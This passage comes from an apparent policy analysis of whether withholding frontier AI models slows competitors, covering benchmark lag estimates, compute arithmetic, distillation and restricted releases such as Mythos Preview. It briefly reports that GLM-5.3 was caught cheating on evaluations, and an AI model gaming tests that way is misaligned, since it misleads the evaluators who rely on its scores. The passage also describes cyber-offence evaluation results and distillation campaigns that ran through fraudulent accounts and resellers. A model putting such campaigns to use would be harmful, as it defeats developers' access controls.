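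| Durability of stock | Drugs expire and prisons use them up | Software keeps working | Weights last indefinitely |
| Ease of copying | Every dose needs ingredients and a willing maker | Rivals built their own versions | Very easy once someone has the weights, and distillation can copy some abilities without them |
| Control over resale | Contracts with distributors, which secret sellers evaded | Terms of service, though some firms sold through resellers | Strong for closed models, none for open weights |
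| Revenue given up | Under 0.25% of Hospira's sales | Very little for Amazon and probably none at once for Microsoft | Potentially most of it for OpenAI and Anthropic, less for Google and Meta |
| Government backing | Italy, Britain and the EU restricted supply, while the US government helped states get drugs | City and state limits, no national law | Mainly export controls on chips, which restrict sellers of chips more than developers |

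Frontier developers look much more like drug makers than like face recognition sellers in their number and barriers to entry. A police department could choose among dozens of face recognition products, while someone who wants the best AI model has only a handful of sellers. But Hospira had no approved competitor for thiopental, and every frontier developer has several. A developer that withholds a model is therefore in a weaker position than Hospira was, unless it is well ahead of the others.

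The compute needed for a given capability becomes cheaper every year, so a mid-sized AI developer can get around the compute barrier by waiting, which a chemical company could not do with drug approval.

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that a model lasts and can be copied. Indiana's six vials of pentobarbital did not add to Ohio's supply, but one openly released model can supply every buyer with suitable hardware. Restraint therefore works only if every developer with the capability refuses to supply it, including any that would otherwise give it away.

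AI developers that keep their model weights private have more control over resale than drug makers had. Lundbeck lost track of its drug after delivery, but the developer of a closed model never delivers the model and can cut off access in the middle of a task.

AI developers have more revenue at stake than Hospira did, which makes restraint less likely. Hospira could abandon thiopental with almost no effect on its shareholders. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion from AI services in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from businesses that pay according to use. Kahn reports that many of these customers can leave with little or no notice. A company refused a new Claude model could therefore quickly take its work to OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic would lose the income and still owe the cloud companies. Withholding one model costs less than leaving the business, since the developer can keep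 selling its older ones, but those may not sell for long in a market where the leaders change every few months.

Google and Meta are closer to Amazon's position in 2020 because most of their revenue comes from advertising. They could more easily afford to hold back a model than specialists such as OpenAI and Anthropic could, but their restraint would matter less to buyers if those two kept selling.

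Government backing could change the answer more than anything a single developer does. A government could limit large training runs through data centre owners or chipmakers, the layers of the supply chain where the fewest firms have to cooperate. Those limits would reach developers that didn't want to hold back, as Britain's export ban reached unwilling drug exporters.

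## How long cheaper models take to catch up

The value of withholding a frontier model depends on how long others take to match it. Most measurements of that lag compare open-weight models, which are usually cheaper to use, with closed ones.

### Counting back from a follower's score

An analyst can measure how far a model lags the frontier by finding when a frontier model first reached the same test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with the Progress Index, a scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

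By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Lags counted on release day are therefore shorter than lags averaged over every day. A buyer who did not need the weights had a shorter wait of 52 days, because Moonshot had offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

All these figures measure past lags, so they can't be used to tell how long an open-weight model will need to reach the frontier as of 3 December, which was Claude Fable 5.2 with a score of 368. A new closed model, however far ahead, doesn't change the lag measured for an existing open-weight model, so the measure can miss a sudden jump at the frontier.

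A developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how long a follower will take to match it, but we can only work that out for past models. Claude Fable 5 had reached a score of 323 by 9 June. Unless another open-weight model got there first, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first to match it, 148 days later. Kimi's lag of 64 days applies only to the highest level it reached, and buyers who wanted the level below had waited more than twice as long.

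Forecasting the lag is harder than measuring it. In *Prediction*, Dborin looked back in the same way, using another Artificial Analysis index, and forecast that a frontier open model would be released on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind.

### Estimates for general ability

Epoch AI's general index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. To measure how far open-weight models lag, Epoch AI takes the best one available on each day and finds the last date on which the frontier model was not clearly better. In October 2025, it reported an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023. For January to May 2026, the average was four months. The gap in scores was about 7 points in the earlier period and 8 in the later one.

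The four-month estimate depends on the word "clearly". To allow for errors in the scores, Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of these samples. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the estimate rises from four months to six.

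The margins of error are large compared with the gap. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval of about 148 to 159 that includes the scores of both GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

Another analysis measured how long open-weight models took to catch up on 17 benchmarks, using fixed scores usually five percentage points apart. The lag was 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. On both kinds, it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and it has grown since.

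Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trailed US ones by an average of seven months from 2023 onward. The average open-weight lag over nearly the same period was shorter, probably because Meta's Llama models kept it short before mid-2024, while Chinese developers were much further behind. Chinese developers now lead among open-weight models. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

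Some published figures fall outside these ranges. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* estimates that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, however, reports a Mozilla estimate that agrees with Epoch AI's.

The estimates disagree partly because they use different tests. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, and OpenAI had released GPT-4o exactly 71 days earlier. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*, which scores models on benchmarks from their own period, finds that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, a lag of more than seven months.

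Government evaluators have tended to find longer lags than Epoch AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for the US government. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most.

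### Cyber capability

The best evidence on a single dangerous capability is about hacking. In July 2026 AISI published results from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each of which needs a particular skill, such as breaking weak cryptography or working out how a finished program functions. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in security, and 19 suit someone with three to ten years. The other eight usually need more than ten years. Each model had five attempts at each task.

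The other test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, which are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Match on the narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
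| Result on the simulated network | As far as Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of a full network run | $46 (about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6) |
| Cost per narrow task that both models always solved | $6.12 ($15.17 for Opus 4.6) | $0.28 ($12.50 for Opus 4.5) |

AISI based its overall estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag on GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. In earlier, unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag was longer than the new estimate on the network test, where it did worse than a closed model that was not the best of its time.

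AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It is also hard to tell why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which puts the open-weight model four months behind by the usual count. But measuring the lag from the older model it matches can hide a jump at the frontier. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, asks models to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%. Both closed models date from April, only two months before GLM-5.2, yet GLM-5.2 had less than half of Mythos Preview's score.

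UK AISI and CAISI (2026) then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. On the same simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the most capable closed models had done so in six or seven.

Kimi K3 made progress on ExploitBench too, but it did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in any of the 41 cases. The best models did in 20. By Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when it came out. An average score can make the substitute look more adequate than it is, because a criminal who needs a working attack gets little from a model that completes most of the steps.

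By October the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed six to seven months behind closed models. That estimate is based on scores from Epoch AI's cyber index, where GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April), while the frontier had reached 171 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

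This result doesn't show that the lag had grown since AISI's tests, because Epoch AI used different benchmarks and counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already out. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that CAISI had published an assessment of the model by 17 September. The lag on release day was therefore at least a month shorter, which puts it within AISI's range.

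Even within hacking, the lag depends on the task. In Z.ai's own results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at detecting flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but far lower on ExploitBench (54.4% against 78.0%). If these figures are right, withholding Mythos 5 would have done little to stop people from finding flaws but might have slowed those who wanted to exploit them.

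### What the cheaper models cost

A full network run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about one-seventieth as much as a run with Opus 4.5, but it didn't get as far. On tasks that both models always solved, which allow a fairer comparison, GLM-5.2 was about 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so someone who rents or owns the hardware would pay a different amount.

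On harder tasks, a closed model can cost less per success. Kimi K3 needed about ten runs for each completed network attack, while the best closed models needed about 1.5, so Kimi K3 would be cheaper per completed attack only if each run cost less than about a sixth as much. Real networks also have defenders, which AISI's simulation lacks, and each of the nine failed attempts would give those defenders a chance to notice the attacker.

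The strongest open-weight models are no longer extremely cheap. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison notes that this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Why the estimates may be wrong

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, which makes its lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

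CAISI's results for software fit that suspicion. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing reported bugs, but 36 points behind on PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI wrote. It also did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, so its lag on that test was more than four months. Tuning may not be the whole explanation, because PortBench involves rewriting entire programs in another language, which is a different kind of work from fixing a bug.

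Easy tests also hide differences between models. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, which leaves almost no room to measure a gap. Cheating can inflate scores too. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating to get correct answers.

Private benchmarks have their own problems, some of which exaggerate the lag. Closed developers have had access to parts of some supposedly private tests. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting can lower the models' scores.

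The true lag is longer than the measured one because of unreleased closed models, as Raschka and Epoch AI both point out. For example, Mantell and Stewart report that Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon 13 days before its public release. Google presumably had a working version even earlier.

Weak elicitation has the opposite effect and can make open-weight models look less capable than they are. Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and settings that get the best work out of a model. AISI made no special effort to do this for open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, scores fell by 5–10%. A determined attacker with the weights could spend months on such improvements, or train the model further.

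CAISI also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal using the public version has to get past those safeguards, so a weaker model that complies may already be more useful to them. The lag may therefore be shorter in practice than CAISI measured.

On balance, these errors probably make the general indexes understate the true lag for ordinary work outside the benchmarks. I expect the estimates to be more accurate for criminal hacking, because better elicitation and missing safeguards partly make up for a weaker model.

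### When frontier performance fits on a home computer

Running a large model takes suitable hardware as well as the weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200 and newer data-centre chips, which few private users own. People can rent such chips, but the rental company has a record of its customers and can cut them off.

Smaller models remove that obstacle, but they take longer to arrive. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. That finding is more than a year old, and small models, like large ones, can be tuned to benchmarks, so they may take longer than a year to catch up on unfamiliar tasks.

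### Ranges for planning

When only one developer holds back, the relevant lag is between rival developers' closed models, and it is much shorter. On Epoch AI's general index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.1 in March and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 in April. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored three points apart and came out in the same month.

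The ranges below are judgements based on the measurements above, and they assume that followers keep up their recent pace.

| What the buyer needs | Likely lag | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Similar general ability from a closed rival | Up to 2 months | Epoch AI's scores for early 2026 |
| Open weights for work that resembles public benchmarks | 2–6 months | Raschka's release-day lags and Epoch AI's averages |
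| Open weights for unfamiliar or long tasks | 6–10 months | CAISI's overall results and the private benchmarks |
| Open weights for specific hacking skills | 4–7 months | AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI |
| Open weights for complete attacks without human help | 5–9 months | AISI's network tests and the exploit results |
| A model that runs on a home computer | Up to 12 months, perhaps more | Epoch AI's 2025 finding |

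Visual and spatial reasoning probably belongs with the unfamiliar tasks. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of furniture assembly, though that test uses only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture.

The table omits biology and chemistry because none of these evaluations measured a lag for dangerous work in either field. CAISI tested how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions, but not whether the answers were correct. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities.

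People who repair software should plan for the short end of a range of catch-up times, because attackers need only one adequate model. A developer arguing that its restraint would achieve nothing should use the long end.

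## How capabilities spread, and which routes a developer can close

Followers have been catching up within months, but during that time the leading developers sold access to most of what they built. If a leader withheld a model, followers would lose some of what helps them catch up, but not all of it. Chips would still get cheaper, for example, but nobody else could train on the model's answers.

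The table shows how each kind of restraint affects the main routes by which a capability spreads. "Closed" means that the restraining developer's own model no longer helps followers, though a rival's model may still help them.

| Route | Not training | Not releasing | Release to chosen users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | Open | Open | Open |
| Better algorithms and data from elsewhere | Open | Open | Open |
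| Published research | Closed for results that need the finished model | Open unless the developer also stops publishing | Open unless the developer also stops publishing |
| Staff who move | Partly closed, as staff have less to take with them | Open | Open |
| Proof that it is possible | Closed | Closed until word gets out | Open |
| Theft of weights | Closed | Open | Open |
| Distillation | Closed | Closed | Narrowed |

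### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

The amount of compute a dollar buys grows each year, by a factor of about 1.3 according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) and about 1.5 according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which traces the trend back six decades. No AI developer can stop this growth by withholding a model.

Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Let *k* be the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. A capability that takes *C* operations today will then take *C*/*k*ᵗ after *t* years. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can reach it when *k*ᵗ = 10, so the wait is

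*t* = log 10 / log *k*.

A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute has to wait twice as long.

Nobody knows *k* precisely. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that *k* is between 2 and 50. An older estimate, based on 231 language models released up to 2023, is that the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months, which makes *k* about 2.7. Bengio and colleagues cite a range of 2 to 6, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues for a much higher figure.

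The last column below assumes that the follower's own compute grows fivefold a year, as compute for the largest training runs has. The wait is then log 10 / log 5*k*.

| *k* | Basis | Wait with fixed compute | Wait with growing compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 40 months | 12 months |
| 2.7 | Halving every 8.4 months | 28 months | 11 months |
| 6 | High end of Bengio and colleagues' range | 15 months | 8 months |
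| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 12 months | 7 months |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months | 5 months |

If a developer's compute stays fixed, the wait varies almost sixfold across Epoch AI's range for *k*. If its compute grows, the choice of *k* matters less, because much of the catching up comes from buying chips. With the best guess for *k*, efficiency gains and compute growth together give a wait of seven months, close to the measured lags for open-weight models. If *k* is nearer to 3, those models have arrived sooner than this calculation predicts, and their developers must have had help beyond efficiency gains and more chips.

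Any single value of *k* is doubtful for several reasons. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow a trend for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found savings from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, but it calls this method quite unreliable. Some estimates also assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time. According to Epoch AI, progress could be up to nine times slower than one such estimate suggests if that assumption is dropped.

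The gains also depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured improvement to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which helps large models far more than small ones. For a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the paper suggests that ten years of progress may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20. At that rate, a *k* of 1.35, someone with a tenth of the compute would need almost eight years to catch up. A large Chinese developer works at a far larger scale, but hobbyists will probably get new capabilities by downloading a model long before they can train one.

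Pilz, Heim and Brown's access and performance effects follow from this arithmetic. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, the follower has 10, and *k* is 10. After a year, the follower's 10 units can do what 100 did at the start, so it gains access to the leader's old capability. But the leader's 100 units can now do what would have taken 1,000 at the start. If the leader has also expanded its compute fivefold, it can do what would have taken 5,000.

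The leader's advantage may still shrink, even on tasks that leave much room for improvement. A research brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) argues that diminishing returns to compute will let modestly funded models approach the best ones in general. If so, withholding a frontier model would gradually have less effect, even on buyers who want the most capable one. But the leaders' budgets are growing faster, which works against this convergence.

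### Papers, staff, proof and theft

Published research lets a follower skip experiments that others have already paid for. This route has narrowed. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

A rough description of a model can be enough for others to build a similar one. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and a small academic team built a similar program within seven months while knowing only the broad outline of its design. The copy scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for the original, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). To close this route, a developer that withholds a model would also have to keep its methods secret.

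A follower that reads about a new method still has to train a model with it, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. It also has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai use only a small share of their research compute for final training runs, which suggests that finding those details still takes a lot of compute. Leaders also read followers' papers, so published research helps both sides.

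Pilz and colleagues think that as papers grew less informative, new methods came to spread mainly through people changing jobs. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and nobody seems to have measured how many months a well-informed recruit saves a new employer. Higher pay draws many researchers to the leading developers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Restraint does little to stop staff from leaving, and it may encourage researchers to finish a cancelled project elsewhere.

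A follower also benefits just from learning that something can be done, because it can then commit money and people to an approach that would have looked too risky before. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other developers produced reasoning models within months. DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the training compute that Epoch AI tentatively guesses for o1. Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

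But competitors may have learned less from o1 than the timing suggests. According to SemiAnalysis, every major laboratory was already publishing research by mid-2024 on giving models more compute when they answer. Some would probably have built a reasoning model without OpenAI's example, though perhaps later.

A developer can keep this route closed only as long as it keeps the capability secret. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so secrecy can last for months. If the developer announces that its model is too dangerous to sell, competitors still learn that the capability is possible.

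Anyone who stole a model's weights would get its whole capability at once. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves, though nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. A developer can rule out theft only by not training the model, because a model it trains but withholds still sits on its servers. Running the model in partners' data centres as well may make it easier to steal, since there are more copies to protect.

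### What distillation can transfer

Of all the routes, distillation depends most on access to the leader's model. In strict distillation, a student model learns from the probability that the leader's model, called the teacher, assigns to every possible next word. Outsiders usually see only the teacher's finished answers, but they can train the student on those. They can also use the teacher to grade the student's work or to generate thousands of practice tasks.

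DeepSeek tried this by using its reasoning model, R1, to train several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares their results with R1's. Size here means the number of weights a model uses at each step. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
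| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of it on the harder AIME problems. On GPQA, a four-choice test, it did not do much better than guessing.

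How much compute distillation saves depends just as heavily on the test. It cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score by a factor of 100 or more on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. Someone who wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than someone who wants a model good at everything.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold. The evidence is patchy, and neither example below measures compute directly. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of the method. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its larger ones. They may have several times fewer weights, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time.

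A student model doesn't need an enormous amount of data. DeepSeek trained its students on 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. But Epoch AI also states that these students had access to R1's probabilities. If so, an outsider with the same number of written answers but no probabilities would probably do worse.

Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Small models distilled from larger ones lose abilities, as those distilled from R1 did, and distilled models may do well on familiar benchmarks but worse elsewhere. A model also has to learn some kinds of reasoning by trial and error, so a follower must build its own practice tasks and pay for the training. Chips remain a constraint even for a developer that distils. Lawfare noted that DeepSeek V4 handles only text, reportedly because the company lacked computing power and cash.

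### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and Claude's marks for other models' answers |
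| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the coordination of tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. If that account is right, MiniMax thought the new model's outputs were more useful for training than those of the previous one.

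More accusations followed in June, when Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. In early September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies, including two that Anthropic had not accused, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of these companies' methods, as quoted in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

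OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed on 30 September. It described an attempt, starting in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before they answer. OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

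Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling it from US models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had been public for only 15 days when K3 came out and joked that training a frontier model in that time deserved a world record. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quoted experts who called the charge political and said that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

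Xian's dates may be too favourable to Moonshot. SemiAnalysis counts 114 days from mid-February to Fable's release, which puts the release around 9 June and gives Moonshot about five weeks. That is still too short to pre-train a large model on Fable's answers, but long enough to add some of them in post-training. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that, according to the US agencies, Moonshot used them at that stage. Fable may therefore have improved K3 somewhat, but it can't explain most of what K3 could do.

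China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that developers in both countries commonly use the technique. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Some US companies also defended distillation. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers not to confuse the technique with unauthorised data collection.

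The evidence makes it likely that several Chinese developers trained on US models' outputs at large scale. There is much less evidence about how far this improved their models. Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, argues that its rivals' progress depends "in significant part" on extraction, a conclusion that makes those controls look more effective. Counts of accounts and exchanges cannot show how much the data helped. That would require comparing the same model trained with and without the data, and nobody outside these companies has seen such a comparison.

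The accusations do show how hard it is to keep followers away from a model on general sale. US developers tightened their controls after DeepSeek's early distillation, but Chinese users kept their access through proxies and resellers, according to a House of Representatives report covered by ASIS International. A release to a few dozen vetted organisations would be much harder to exploit, since 13 million exchanges from one of them would stand out. But a large bank might send 800,000 requests in ordinary use, so one dishonest customer could still supply enough examples to teach a narrow skill.

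### How much withholding would slow followers

If followers learn from the leader's outputs and example, withholding a model slows them too, so the measured lag between leader and followers underestimates the delay that withholding would cause.

The arithmetic above gives a rough estimate of this effect. If distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of *d*, losing it adds log *d* / log *k* years to the wait when the follower's compute is fixed, or log *d* / log(5*k*) years when it grows fivefold a year. With *k* at 10 and compute growing at that rate, losing a threefold saving adds a little over three months, and losing a twofold to fivefold saving adds about two to five months. A six-month lag would then become eight to eleven months.

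That estimate could be too low because it leaves out the value of the leader's example and assumes that *k* doesn't depend on the leader's decision. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from better training data, including text generated by stronger models. Without those models, *k* might be smaller for followers.

But the estimate applies only if no other teacher is available. According to the US agencies, the six Chinese developers drew on variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its requests. If Anthropic withheld a model and OpenAI released a similar one two months later, followers would wait roughly two months for a teacher of that quality. Customers could also turn to OpenAI's model then, so the followers' delay would hardly matter to anyone who did not need open weights.

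Followers can also train on the output of one another's models. Thinking Machines, a US developer, used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Withholding a model therefore deprives followers only of training data that no available model can generate.

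They also make their own discoveries. DeepSeek invented a more efficient way for a model to keep track of earlier text, and a more efficient method of reinforcement learning. A shortage of chips gives such companies a reason to try risky ideas, and they lose less from a failed experiment than a leader with much larger training runs would. Kimi K3 even outscored Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' set of benchmarks, which imitation alone would not easily explain, although SemiAnalysis' staff still preferred Fable for daily work.

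Still, followers would probably struggle to replace everything they get from the leaders. OpenAI and Google developed the transformer-based language model, the scaling laws that relate compute to performance, and the reasoning model. Large developers have the chips to test ideas that work only at scale, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* found that some of the most valuable advances do little for small models or make them worse. If every leader stopped training larger models, followers would have to find the next advance of that kind with a fraction of the compute.

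The leader's absence could also make followers richer. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had passed $200 million by the time it raised $2 billion in May. One percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue for the first half of 2026 is about $330 million. Gaining customers who spend that much could more than double Moonshot's revenue and pay for a good deal of compute. Price would not deter them, since K3 cost $15 per million output tokens at launch, against $50 for Fable.

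Most of those customers would probably go to OpenAI or Google first, because they sell more capable models and face fewer political objections from US companies. The money would then speed up the leader's closest rivals more than the open-weight developers. If all the closed developers withheld the same capability, they could keep selling their older models, and followers would gain few customers until they offered something better. Followers would also have no stronger teacher model to learn from, so the extra two to five months are most plausible in this case.

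## What happened when frontier models were withheld

Developers have rarely announced a finished model and then withheld it, so only a few cases can test these estimates. An early one is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news, so it at first published only the smallest of the four versions. It released larger ones in May and August and the largest on 5 November. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University had trained a model of the same size and similar quality, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. They published its weights on 22 August, 189 days after OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI's restraint delayed access to a model of that size by about six months. Withholding the largest version for another 75 days delayed almost nobody, because leakage had already risen to nearly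 1.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that could find software flaws and turn them into working attacks better than all but the most skilled people. Over the previous few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

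Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. It named eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Everyone else had no access, including most security firms and any business that wanted the model for ordinary programming.

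Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test new ones on a less capable model first. It also wanted to give defenders a head start, because it expected other developers to reach the same capability before long. Anthropic was therefore trying only to delay the spread of the capability, so the restraint should be judged by how long the delay lasted and what defenders did in the meantime.

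### How far ahead the model was

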